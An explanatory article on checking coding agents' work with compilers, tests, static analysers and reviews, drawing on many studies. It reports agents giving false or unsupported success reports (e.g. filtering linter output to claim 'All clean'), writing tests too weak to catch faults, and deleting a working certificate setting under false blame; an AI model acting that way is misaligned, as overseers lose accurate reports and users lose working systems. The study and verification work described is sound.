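# Checking the work of coding agents: compilers, tests, static analysis and review matched to risk

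## What counts as a check that a coding agent cannot manufacture?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it marks the task as done. The model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the agent harness, runs the commands in that text, returns their output to the model and enforces any limits the user has set. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also counts memory, sandboxes and validators as parts of the harness.

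Anthropic's developer documentation page *Agent loop* gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for auth.ts. The model calls the test command, and the harness runs it and returns three failures. The model reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again, getting three passes. It then writes that it has fixed the bug and that all three tests pass. The loop ends because that reply contains no tool call.

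Codex stops in the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user instead. Nothing in this basic loop compares the message with what happened. In the auth.ts example, the closing sentence is true, but the loop would have ended even if it were false.

A coding agent's run leaves a diff, the set of lines that the change adds and removes. Most teams put the diff into a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. Opening a pull request usually starts continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests the software on machines separate from the author's, then posts the result beside the proposal.

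Every test also needs an oracle, the testers' term for whatever tells a right answer from a wrong one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns "false", which is correct because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The tester has to get that rule from somewhere other than the function, which is easy for leap years. For most software, nobody has worked out the right answers in advance, and the oracle may have to be a written specification, an older version of the program or somebody's opinion.

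### Three questions to ask of any check

A check is external if the agent being checked cannot control its standard, how it is run or how its result is recorded.

In the earlier auth.ts example, if a colleague wrote the three tests last year, the standard is external. But the agent ran the tests itself in its own workspace, and the only record most users will read is the agent's closing sentence. If CI runs the same tests on the pull request, the run and the record are also external, provided the agent cannot edit the tests or the CI settings.

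The standard is the easiest of the three to lose without noticing. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had Claude Code rebuild ten Linux utilities from their manuals. In the agent's version of `less`, a program for paging through text, eleven command-line options did nothing because the code parsed and stored them but never used them. Yet 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, in part because some of the agent's tests checked only that the program accepted an option. The rebuilt `make`, a tool that builds other software, passed every agent-written test but at first could build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on the Linux kernel and 17 other packages exposed the problem, and the repairs took about another week.

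*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes how, when an agent writes tests and code together and revises each in light of the other, the two can match while both miss the requirement. In most of that system's failed cases, the code passed the agent's tests but failed the repository's own tests, which the researchers had held back.

Control over execution matters even when the test is sound. Over a long session an agent installs packages, sets variables and starts services, and a test that passes in that workspace may depend on any of them. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) compared the packages that agent-written projects declare with those they load when they run. It found gaps that functional tests miss, including "hidden dependencies", which the code needs but the agent never listed. According to *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), 31.7% of agent-generated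 projects fail to run in a clean environment with only what the agent supplied. That figure includes projects whether or not they had passed a test beforehand, so it is only a rough guide to how often a pass in the agent's workspace would mislead.

An agent may also run nothing at all. In the trials reported in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its finished demonstration program every time, GPT-5 in 53% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may well run their programs more often, but an agent that can choose whether to run a check may still skip it.

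The record of a check can be wrong even when the check and the standard it applies are real. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a tool that scans code for likely errors and bad style. The agent filtered the output down to one line, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and reported "All clean." That line showed only that the linter had run, and a later check found a formatting error. In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result belonged to an older version, and the new one had not yet started.

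Of 435 work reports that the same researchers sampled from real sessions, 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The sessions came from public repositories whose developers had agreed to logging, so the share elsewhere could be quite different. The errors seem to be mostly false claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, all nine final reports that lacked support in the record were claims of completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. On these small numbers, an agent's admission of failure is much better evidence than its claim of success.

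### False passes and false alarms

A check can err in two ways. A false pass is a wrong change that the check accepts. A false alarm is a correct change, or a correct line, that the check reports as faulty. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) provides a notation for defining these errors precisely for a single test. For a test *t* and a version of the code *R*, Oracle_R(*t*) is the result that *t* ought to give on *R*. The test is a true positive if it fails and Oracle_R(*t*) = fail. It follows that a failure where Oracle_R(*t*) = pass is a false alarm, and a pass where Oracle_R(*t*) = fail is a false pass. A whole change can be a false pass even when every test gives the result it should, because the change may be wrong in some respect that no test covers.

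Gao (2026) traces one false pass line by line in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*. The task was to fix the `flush` command of an output wrapper in the web framework Django, so that text waiting in memory would appear at once. The project's official test writes some text, calls `flush`, writes again, and then checks whether the underlying output was ever flushed. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, put a flush inside the *write* command and left the explicit `flush` command broken. The test passed because the writes had flushed the output. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit call, the patch failed the test. The patch also crashed on outputs that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before the change.

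Nobody had tampered with that test, and the agent had not written it. An external check can still be a weak one.

When an agent tests its own work, a failing result can be wrong almost as often as a passing one. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten coding agents build software features in successive stages and scored each stage with hidden tests. The key tests were "fail-to-pass", meaning that they fail on the reference code before the feature exists and pass once it does. The agents' last test run passed in 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests. Of the stages where the last test run failed, 45.2% passed the hidden tests. The overall rate was 50.4%, so a pass from the agent's own testing raised the chance that the code was right by about two percentage points.

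The researchers checked whether the hidden tests were at fault by looking at 60 stages where the agent's tests had passed and the hidden ones had not. In every case, the first expectation that the code failed to meet had a basis in the specifications or the starting code.

A check may also neither pass nor fail. In one of Gao's cases, an agent repairing pytest, a program that runs tests, deleted a return value from a function that pytest needs in order to start, so none of the selected tests ran. Gao records such a result as "unknown", separate from "fail". The distinction matters because in another case an agent claimed a fix after both test suites it had requested came back unknown.

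### The main checks compared

The table lists the checks most teams have available. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* gives minutes for CI, days for a human tester and weeks for production.

| Check | What it takes as its standard | Speed | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The rules of the language and the declared types | Seconds to minutes | Code that builds, then crashes or computes the wrong thing |
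| Static analyser (examines code without running it) | A list of known fault patterns | Seconds to minutes | A fault that matches no pattern, such as a wrong price rule |
| Existing tests | Behaviour that earlier developers wrote down | Minutes | New behaviour that no test covers; an assertion that the wrong operation satisfies |
| Agent-written tests | The agent's reading of the task | Minutes | A misreading that test and code share |
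| Second agent | The requirement it receives, plus what the model learned in training | Minutes | A missing feature that looks present in the code |
| Human reviewer | The requirement, the team's conventions and personal experience | Hours to days | Plausible code in a diff too long to read closely |
| Behaviour in production | What users and machines actually experience | Days to weeks | A fault on a rare path, or a wrong result that nobody reports |

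Reading down the second column is more useful than asking which check is best. A compiler is entirely outside the agent's influence, but it has no information about what the user wanted. A second agent may have the full requirement but share the first agent's blind spots.

### Independence comes in degrees

Few checks are wholly external or wholly the agent's own. Mughal and Bilal rank one kind, comparing a program with a reference version, by how independent the reference is. A reference that other people developed separately is the most independent. Agreement among several versions written by one model is the least independent, because they can all share the same misunderstanding. They add that a well-tested reference may in practice be a better guide than a defective specification, so a check's independence limits how much its verdict can be trusted but doesn't guarantee that the verdict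 is right.

Tests that an agent derives from somebody else's specification fall in between. Shafique and colleagues had their agents extract a checklist from the manual and write tests from it before writing any code, so the tests could not be copied from the finished program. This did not prevent the failure with `less`, because an agent still had to turn each sentence of the manual into a test, and some of the tests checked too little. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) measures how well agents do this kind of translation. Four coding agents built checking programs from written specifications, and none produced a faithful one in more than 63% of 291 tasks. Some of the programs missed violations, and others raised false alarms because they were stricter than the specification.

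The flush case shows that even in CI, the code under test runs inside the check and helps produce the evidence, so a change to that code can alter the evidence without anyone editing the test.

### Fixed verdicts and judgements

Deterministic checks return the same verdict every time on the same input. Thoughtworks' *Feedback sensors for coding agents* (2026) lists compilers, linters, structural tests and test suites as deterministic (test suites only if their results do not depend on timing or network conditions). A review by a person or a model is a judgement, so a second review may reach a different verdict. In its advice on when an agent may stop, Anthropic's *Best practices* distinguishes a script that can block the end of a run until a test passes from a fresh model that can try to refute the result.

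A check can be repeatable whatever the source of its standard, so a fixed verdict isn't necessarily better than a judgement. Mughal and Bilal therefore separate repeatability from the source of the standard. The Django test accepts the faulty flush patch on every run, but a reviewer who reads the requirement might reject it at least some of the time.

Reviews by agents vary from one round to the next. In the work on `grep`, a text-search tool, agents missed an absent option in four rounds of audit before a later round caught it. In another round, an auditor objected that the program accepted a negative limit on the number of matching lines. The agent changed this, but the next auditor reread the manual, found that a negative limit means no limit, and reversed the change. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. A failed build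 can therefore block a change without discussion, but someone needs to check a reviewer's objection against the requirement before the agent acts on it.

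## Why is the agent's own judgement of its code not enough?

A coding agent that misunderstands a program when it edits the code will probably still misunderstand it when it checks the edit. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent added calls to set up some database tables and wrote that the tables would now exist before two background processes queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Rereading the change would hardly have helped an agent that already believed it would work, whereas restarting the server produced new evidence that the fix had failed.

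Agents are wrong about the code more often than about the request. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined the claims agents made while writing patches and found that 5.5% of those about what the task required were faulty, compared with 13.5% of those about the existing code and 14.7% of those about how a fix would work. Usually the agent had found real code but misdescribed it; only about one faulty claim in nine referred to a wrong or nonexistent object. So when an agent checks its change against the request again, it is mostly rechecking the part it got right.

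*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) splits self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. According to *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), Tyen and colleagues found that models often fail to locate errors that they can correct once shown where they are. Li found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did, according to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), because the errors that remain in a stronger model's work are deeper.

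A model that reviews its own answers can also spoil right ones. Suppose it gets a share *p* of its answers right, and on review it repairs a fraction *r* of the wrong answers and breaks a fraction *b* of the right ones. Its accuracy then changes by (1 − *p*)*r* − *pb*. At *p* = 0.5, the review improves accuracy whenever *r* is larger than *b*. At *p* = 0.95, there are nineteen right answers for every wrong one, so *r* has to be more than nineteen times *b*. A reliable outside verdict reduces this risk because it shows which answers to leave alone.

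### Early studies of self-correction

In 2023, several groups proposed that a model could improve its output by criticising it. *Self-Refine* (2023) set out the basic loop, which needs no extra training. One model produces an answer, writes feedback on it and revises it, then repeats the feedback and revision until it meets a stopping condition.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested such loops on school mathematics, common-sense questions and questions that require several facts. Each model answered, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Llama 2, an open model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% over two rounds. GPT-3.5 changed its answer on about a quarter of the problems, and it replaced right answers with wrong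 ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

The loop did help when the researchers used the answer key to stop it as soon as the model had the right answer, which raised GPT-4's score to 97.5%. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction had used answer keys in this way, which is impossible when the answer is unknown.

These results are about reasoning rather than code, and most of the models answered only 200 questions per subject. The losses also varied a lot. GPT-4 Turbo's mathematics score fell by only 0.5 to 1.5 points after two rounds of review, depending on the wording of the review request.

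Programs are easier to check than word problems because a computer can run them. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) gave models the results of each task's unit tests, so the models didn't have to detect failures themselves. When a program failed, the model had to explain the failure and write a repair. The researchers compared this with using the same number of attempts to write new programs from scratch.

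On a set of programming puzzles, GPT-4 did only 1.05 times as well as the fresh attempts when it wrote ten first drafts and repaired each one once. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it did slightly worse than the fresh attempts, at 0.97 times. In a small trial, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6% when human programmers, rather than GPT-4, explained the failures. GPT-4 could evidently write many of the repairs it had missed if someone else worked out what was wrong.

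*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research on self-correction up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks by prompting itself for feedback. Some of the studies that reported success had used answer keys. Others had started with a poor prompt, so the correction step only supplied instructions the model should have had from the start.

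The survey also found exceptions. Models improved their answers when these were much easier to check than to produce, as in the Game of 24, where the player must combine four given numbers to make 24. They also improved them when they had a reliable outside tool, such as a program that runs code, and after training on large collections of feedback, often with more than 100,000 examples.

### Later tests of unaided revision

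The models in those studies are long out of date, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 problems from 11 fields and had them revise their answers with and without guidance. Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8% and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1%. With specific feedback on what was wrong, large models came close to perfect scores within five rounds.

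The cleanest comparison for code comes from *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026). Seven models wrote programs for three sets of Python tasks, then revised each one in two separate ways. In Self-Refine, the model criticised the program without running it, and in Self-Debug it received the results of execution. Self-Refine broke more programs than it fixed in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and task set, lowering the share of correct programs by up to 8.07 percentage points. It raised the share in four. Self-Debug raised it in 16, by up to 9.57 points, and never lowered it. Both methods started from the same programs, so luck in the first draft cannot explain the difference.

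According to Farrag's *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), Kim's *Understanding Regression in Code Self-Refinement* (2026) found that revising a program without running it can introduce failures even if the program already passes its tests. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* found that Self-Refine did not reliably make programs more correct on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

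*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a placebo-controlled study of small code models in which executing the code helped. The study attributed the benefit to the failing test, which gives the model a concrete case that the program gets wrong, rather than to the model looking at the problem again.

Predicting what code will do does not seem to be a substitute for running it. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), two open models predicted their programs' output and revised the programs accordingly. They did no better than with a single attempt, and sometimes worse, because they often mispredicted the output and ignored the feedback. Training the models to predict execution improved their results, which fits the exception that Kamoi and colleagues made for training. An agent can also write and run its own tests, but *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026)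 reports that these can misdirect its debugging.

### Current agents judging finished code

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 requests built from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handled each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code left after the previous request. Hidden tests graded every step, and the agent never learned the result.

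The researchers also collected pairs of implementations, one correct and one incorrect, that the same model had written for the same request. They asked all ten models to accept or reject each implementation. The models were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The more lenient models accepted 77–95% of the incorrect implementations, and the stricter ones rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

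Even very little outside information did help. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one round to repair the code. The share of chains that ended with every hidden test passing rose from 51% to 59% on average. Restarting an agent on the same code without the message did not help, so the gain came from the message.

Uncaught mistakes also make later work harder. When agents' earlier code contained a missed error, they failed the next request 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they started the same request from the original developers' code. When their earlier code had passed the hidden tests, they did nearly as well starting from it as from the developers' code.

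Newer models notice some of their own errors. When its work on one request broke or failed a test, Claude Opus 5.5 got that test to pass by the end of the next request in 30.1% of cases, without any message about the failure. Kimi K3 did so in 7.9% of cases.

Farrag's results are more favourable still. Six current models reviewed short Python and Java functions, and with labels corrected for benchmark errors they missed only about 1% of the faulty ones. When they gave only a verdict, they wrongly rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. The gap between the two studies is probably due in large part to the code being reviewed. Farrag's functions were self-contained and had planted faults, while reviewers in BOBA needed to understand more of the surrounding project. The wrong code in BOBA also came from agents that had already finished their own checks and submitted it, so the easy mistakes had mostly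 gone.

Even good reviewers can do harm if they also edit the code. When Farrag's models rejected a program that the tests had classed as correct, 17.5% of their edits broke the program or would not run. Some of those programs turned out to have real faults, but among those that still counted as correct after closer checking, 28.9% of the edits failed in one of these ways, with a wide margin of error (14.1% to 43.7%).

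A rival explanation for poor self-review is that models treat their own text differently from text that comes from elsewhere. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) presented wrong claims from an agent's reasoning, word for word, as coming from outside. Models then named and rejected the claims more often, while telling them to distrust themselves had no such effect. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a study by Tsui of 14 open models without built-in reasoning. The models failed to correct errors in their own output that they corrected when given them as external input, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%.

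This is only part of the problem, because the BOBA reviewers did little better than guessing even though they did not know who had written the code. Showing the code to a fresh session as somebody else's work may help a model catch slips that it can recognise, but it gives the model no new information about how the program behaves.

### When somebody wrongly blames the work

An agent may also judge its work correctly and then damage it under pressure. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, built 365 tasks that each include a claim, made by a person or written in a project file, that an agent's finished work caused a later problem. The work is always correct and the files the agent can read support it, but the facts that would settle the dispute are on an outside system. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for those facts.

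In one task, a manager blames a website's certificate setting for a mismatch and asks the agent to fix it. No replacement certificate exists, so removing the setting cuts off the site's secure connections. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this but removed the setting anyway. Three other models kept the setting and asked for the provider to check.

After the agent finished, the researchers measured damage by replaying fixed events, such as 60 secure connections to that website. Across 14 models running in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged work in the smallest share of runs (12.5%) and MiniMax M2.7 in the largest (60.06%). Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.66%. In 59% of the damaging runs by each of the two Claude models, the agent had first cited the evidence that the work was right, but didn't act on that sound judgement.

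Agents did not benefit much from having just built and verified the work themselves. They used evidence to resist the accusation about seven percentage points less often than agents that had inherited the work with saved evidence, although the average harm was slightly lower.

A simple rule required new evidence that the agent could check in its workspace before it deleted or reversed verified work. The rule reduced the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 across four harnesses. But all the accusations in these tasks were false, so the results do not show how often the rule would stop an agent from fixing a real fault.

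False blame seems much less dangerous when the agent can check it. In BOBA, Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra at random, and about 98% of the resulting repair rounds left the work passing. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol damaged work in 48.2% of runs. In BOBA, the model had the specification and could run the code, and it was not told that any particular part of its work was wrong. Either difference might explain the gap.

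### An audit against a frozen specification

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) is a case study that appears to show an agent checking its own work very successfully. It describes a major change to a 717,725-line program that runs inside a code editor. Closing a panel in the program used to stop the AI request running in it. After the change, the request had to continue and reappear intact when the user reopened the panel. No existing test covered that behaviour, and no human reviewed the new code.

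An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol first wrote a specification. In 14 further sessions, it compared the specification with the source code, made about 85 corrections and extended the plan from 110 files to 160. Abenhaïm then froze the specification. The agent wrote the code in under two and a half hours, and a separate session fixed the compiler, type and unit-test errors. The code then went through 17 audits against the frozen specification, each in a new session, which led to 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped when two audits in a row found nothing. The work took three days and cost $2,430. Abenhaïm saw no bugs in the program's first run or in about thirty later sessions of use.

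Freezing the text was useful because the agent could not resolve a mismatch by changing the goal. Each audit compared the text with the code, both of which existed outside the session, so the agent was not relying on its memory of what it had done. This is a good way to find missing or half-finished features, which were one of the main causes of failure in BOBA.

But the text, though fixed, was not independent, because the agent had written it and Abenhaïm had only skimmed it. If it misstated what users needed, code that matched it would still pass every audit. The audits were not external either, since they all used the same agent and the stopping rule depended on that agent's own count of findings.

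The counts are also hard to interpret. Nobody independently confirmed that all 116 corrections were necessary, and some may have repaired damage from earlier ones. The fifth audit led to only two corrections, but the next ten led to another 62, so one low count was not a good reason to stop. Two audits that find nothing are better evidence, though the agents that rebuilt `grep` failed to notice a missing option four times in a row.

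The case did have external checks. The compiler and type checker did not depend on the agent's reading of the task, and the project's large existing test suite showed no regressions after the change. For the new behaviour, the main outside evidence is that Abenhaïm, whose company makes the agent, used the program and it worked. This was a single project with no comparison run, so nobody knows how the program would have behaved if the audits had stopped after the fifth.

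## What can compilers and static analysers establish without running the code?

The compiler and type checker in Abenhaïm's project worked only from the program's text, as static analysers do. Such tools can cover every path through the code, including paths that no test takes.

### What a clean build guarantees

A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, has one of the strictest compilers in common use. The Rust function below should return the average of each window of neighbouring numbers in a list. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and a window size of 2, it should return 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

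```rust
fn moving_averages(values: &[f64], window: usize) -> Vec<f64> {
    let mut averages = Vec::new();
    for start in 0..values.len() - window {
        let total: f64 = values[start..start + window].iter().sum();
        averages.push(total / window as f64);
    }
    averages
}
```

The compiler first checks syntax, that is, whether the characters form legal statements. A missing brace would stop the build at this stage. Code that passes has a definite structure, but it may still use names that were never defined.

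Next, the compiler looks up the names. If the agent had typed `average.push`, the build would fail, because nothing called `average` exists. If this check passes, every name refers to some declaration, though it may be the wrong one. Models sometimes invent package names, and attackers can register these names and publish malware under them, as the teaching site Real Python warns in a tutorial on reviewing AI-generated code. An invented name then refers to a real package, so the build raises no error.

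Type checking establishes that each operation receives the kind of value it is declared to take. In the example, `total` is a decimal number and `window` a whole number, so Rust would reject the division without the conversion `as f64`. Type checkers also usually catch calls to invented methods. In an example from Real Python, mypy reports a call to `read_toml`, a plausible-sounding method that Python's `Path` class does not have. But a type checker can use only the information that programmers put into the types. If a function takes a price and a discount, both of type `f64`, a call that swaps them will compile.

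The last step checks ownership, which is Rust's speciality. Every value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code may borrow the value through either any number of read-only references or a single reference that can change it. No reference may outlive the value. If the agent passed ownership of `averages` to another function after the loop and then tried to return it, the build would fail, because `moving_averages` would no longer own the list. Ordinary Rust code that passes this step can't use memory after freeing it, free it twice, or let two threads change the same data at once without coordination.

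The function above passes all four steps but returns too few values. A list of *n* numbers has *n* − *w* + 1 windows of length *w*, but the loop runs only *n* − *w* times, so the function returns 1.5 and 2.5 and leaves out 3.5. (The bug is from Real Python, translated from Python to Rust.) The result still matches the declared type, a list of decimals. A call with a window longer than the list also compiles, but it crashes the program because Rust doesn't check for this until the program runs.

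Other languages guarantee less. Python's own compiler stops after checking syntax, so a misspelled name causes an error only when the program reaches that line. Python teams therefore add linters and type checkers to perform the later steps. TypeScript adds types to JavaScript, but a programmer can give a value the type `any`, which turns off most checking wherever that value goes.

Rust also has `unsafe` blocks, in which the programmer can use raw pointers and other operations whose memory safety the compiler does not verify. An agent translating a C program into Rust can therefore copy the C pointer handling almost line by line and get a clean build with few of Rust's guarantees.

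Researchers who work on such translation therefore measure whether the result compiles, whether it behaves like the original, and how much of it is unsafe. *AdaTrans* (2026) uses all three measures, and *Req2Rust* (2026) uses them to compare its own agent with Claude Code. A good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on another. In *ENCRUST* (2026), for example, a project that builds can still contain unsafe functions, because a function may keep its unsafe body if the model fails to write a safe version that compiles.

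*From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) describes a typical loop. The agent proposes an implementation, compiles it, runs it against tests, and revises it in response to compiler errors or the point where its behaviour differs from the C program's. Unsafe blocks are acceptable only where an operation needs them, such as a call into C, and a function that contains one must still be safe to call. In *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025), the prompt requires Claude Code to produce code that compiles, is "100% safe" and passes every test. A separate agent adds tests that compare the translation with the C program, which serves as the oracle.

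### How static analysis finds faults

A static analyser looks for likely faults in code that the language allows. The simplest analysers match patterns. Bandit, an open-source security scanner for Python, parses a program into a tree of statements and expressions and runs small checks over it. Semgrep, which covers many languages, uses rules that resemble the code they match. Pattern rules are quick to run and easy to write, but they can depend on superficial details. Real Python points out that Bandit and the linter Ruff find hardcoded passwords and keys by variable name, so they report a key stored in `SECRET_KEY` but may miss the same key under an ordinary name.

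Data-flow analysis follows values from one statement to the next. For each statement *s*, the analyser works out which facts may hold just before it, IN(*s*), and just after it, OUT(*s*):

OUT(*s*) = GEN(*s*) ∪ (IN(*s*) − KILL(*s*))

GEN(*s*) contains the facts that statement *s* creates, and KILL(*s*) contains the facts it invalidates. Where two branches of the program meet, IN is the union of the sets leaving each branch. The analyser repeats the calculation, including around loops, until none of the sets change.

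In taint tracking, the facts take the form "an outsider may control this variable". The analyser needs lists of sources, where outside data enters the program; sinks, where such data could do harm; and sanitisers, functions that make the data harmless. The following lines look up a user whose name arrives in a web request.

```python
name = request.args["name"]                                 # 1
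label = name.strip()                                        # 2
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + label + "'"  # 3
cursor.execute(query)                                       # 4
user = cursor.fetchone()                                    # 5
```

Line 1 reads from a source, so the set of tainted variables becomes {name}. Line 2 trims spaces from the ends, which does not make the text safe, so the set becomes {name, label}. Line 3 builds `query` from `label`, and the set becomes {name, label, query}. Line 4 passes `query` to a sink, and the analyser reports a path from line 1 to line 4.

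The report is correct. If a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1`, every row in the table satisfies the condition, and line 5 returns the first user. Writing `cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (label,))` fixes this by making the database treat the input only as a value to compare. `label` is still tainted, but it no longer becomes part of the query text, so the change removes both the vulnerability and the alert.

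The result depends heavily on the lists. If line 2 called the company's own cleaning function instead of `strip`, the analyser would raise a false alarm unless somebody had listed that function as a sanitiser. If the name came from a message queue that nobody had listed as a source, the analyser would raise no alert. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, cite evidence that even mature taint analysers make both mistakes, because fixed lists do not fit every application.

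Tools also differ in scope and speed. CodeQL stores the whole program in a database and can follow data across functions, so it may find a flaw whose source and sink are in different files. Semgrep and Bandit are fast enough to run after every line an agent writes, but CodeQL is too slow for that.

### Soundness and completeness

An analyser is sound for a given kind of fault if it reports every program that has the fault (no false passes), and complete if it reports only programs that have it (no false alarms). Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no analyser that always finishes can be both sound and complete for any non-trivial question about what programs do.

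Suppose the program in the example is changed so that it replaces `label` with the fixed word "guest" whenever a setting called `demo` is on, and runs the query only when `demo` is on. User input can then never reach the database. But the analyser merges the results from both branches, treats `label` as possibly tainted, and reports a flow that cannot happen. Tracking each combination of conditions separately would avoid this false report, but the number of combinations can double with every new condition, so most tools approximate.

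Rust's designers chose soundness for memory errors in safe code, so the compiler rejects some harmless programs. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes most security scanners as deliberately conservative too. For example, they raise an alert if user input merely appears to flow into a database query. But they are cautious only about the faults they check for, so in practice most are neither sound nor complete.

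Lunghi and colleagues measured both kinds of error by running Bandit and Semgrep on working programs written by three models and judging the security of the same programs by other means. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks with separate security tests, 62% to 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model. The analysers flagged only 4% to 6% of those insecure programs.

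The analysers found a much larger share of the insecure programs on RiskyPy, whose designers had picked tasks that lead models to write code that Bandit or Semgrep flags. They caught 80% to 94% of the insecure programs, but 39% to 52% of the programs they flagged were secure. About half of all the working programs were insecure, so a flagged program was barely more likely to be insecure than a working program picked at random. A language model judged which programs were secure. What counts as secure is partly a matter of opinion, as two human experts agreed with each other on only 66% of the programs. The model matched them in 85% of the cases where they agreed.

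### Analyser reports in the agent's loop

Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, had GPT-4o write short Python programs for 470 security-sensitive tasks. Bandit and Pylint, a general code checker, then examined each program, and the model revised it for up to ten rounds, with each warning shown at the line it referred to. The researchers kept a revision only if it scored at least as well as the previous version on a combined measure of tests and warnings. The table gives the results when the model received all the warnings at once.

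| Share of programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a Bandit security warning | 44.7% | 14.3% |
| With a readability warning | 84.2% | 12.3% |
| With a reliability warning | 54.6% | 10.8% |
| With a maintainability warning | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| With a Pylint error | 20.4% | 14.5% |
| Passing all their tests | 38.2% | 47.8% |

The model was good at mechanical repairs, such as adding documentation or deleting unused imports, but much worse at fixing errors that affected the program's behaviour. Most of the gains came in the first three or four rounds. The rise in correctness is not clearly due to the analysers, because the prompts also included details of failed tests. The security figure is a count of warnings from Bandit, which also supplied the feedback, so it would fall whether the model repaired a flaw or only rewrote it in a form that Bandit does not detect.

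Lunghi and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish between those two possibilities. In a method they call Steering, Semgrep runs after each line the model writes. When it raises an alert, the harness deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The researchers then judged the finished programs without relying on the analysers.

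For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, the share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose from 10.0% to 57.1%. The share that worked and were actually secure rose only about a quarter as much, from 52.5% to 64.4%. The share that worked at all fell from 96.3% to 82.2%.

The same pattern held when the researchers tested four ways of feeding alerts to three models on RiskyPy. The share of working, alert-free programs rose significantly in all 12 combinations, but the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek. Two older Qwen2.5 models gained nothing overall. With the larger of them, Steering raised the share of secure programs from 42.0% to 56.6%, but the share that worked fell from 82.6% to 62.6%.

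The kind of repair explained much of the difference between the models. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a hardened one takes a small, local edit, and the rule for this repair was the only one that helped more than one model. Removing `eval`, a function that runs text as code, often means restructuring the program around it. DeepSeek did this well, while the Qwen models broke far more programs than they repaired.

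With DeepSeek on RiskyPy, Self-Refine scored 63.5%, nearly as high as Steering, even though it uses no analyser. Perhaps the flaws in RiskyPy are familiar enough for a strong model to recognise once it looks for them. But Self-Refine used about 18 times as many output tokens as a single attempt, while Steering used 1.7 times as many.

All of these programs were short and were written by models without an agent harness. An agent that runs its own tests might notice some of the breakage.

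### How secure is agents' code now?

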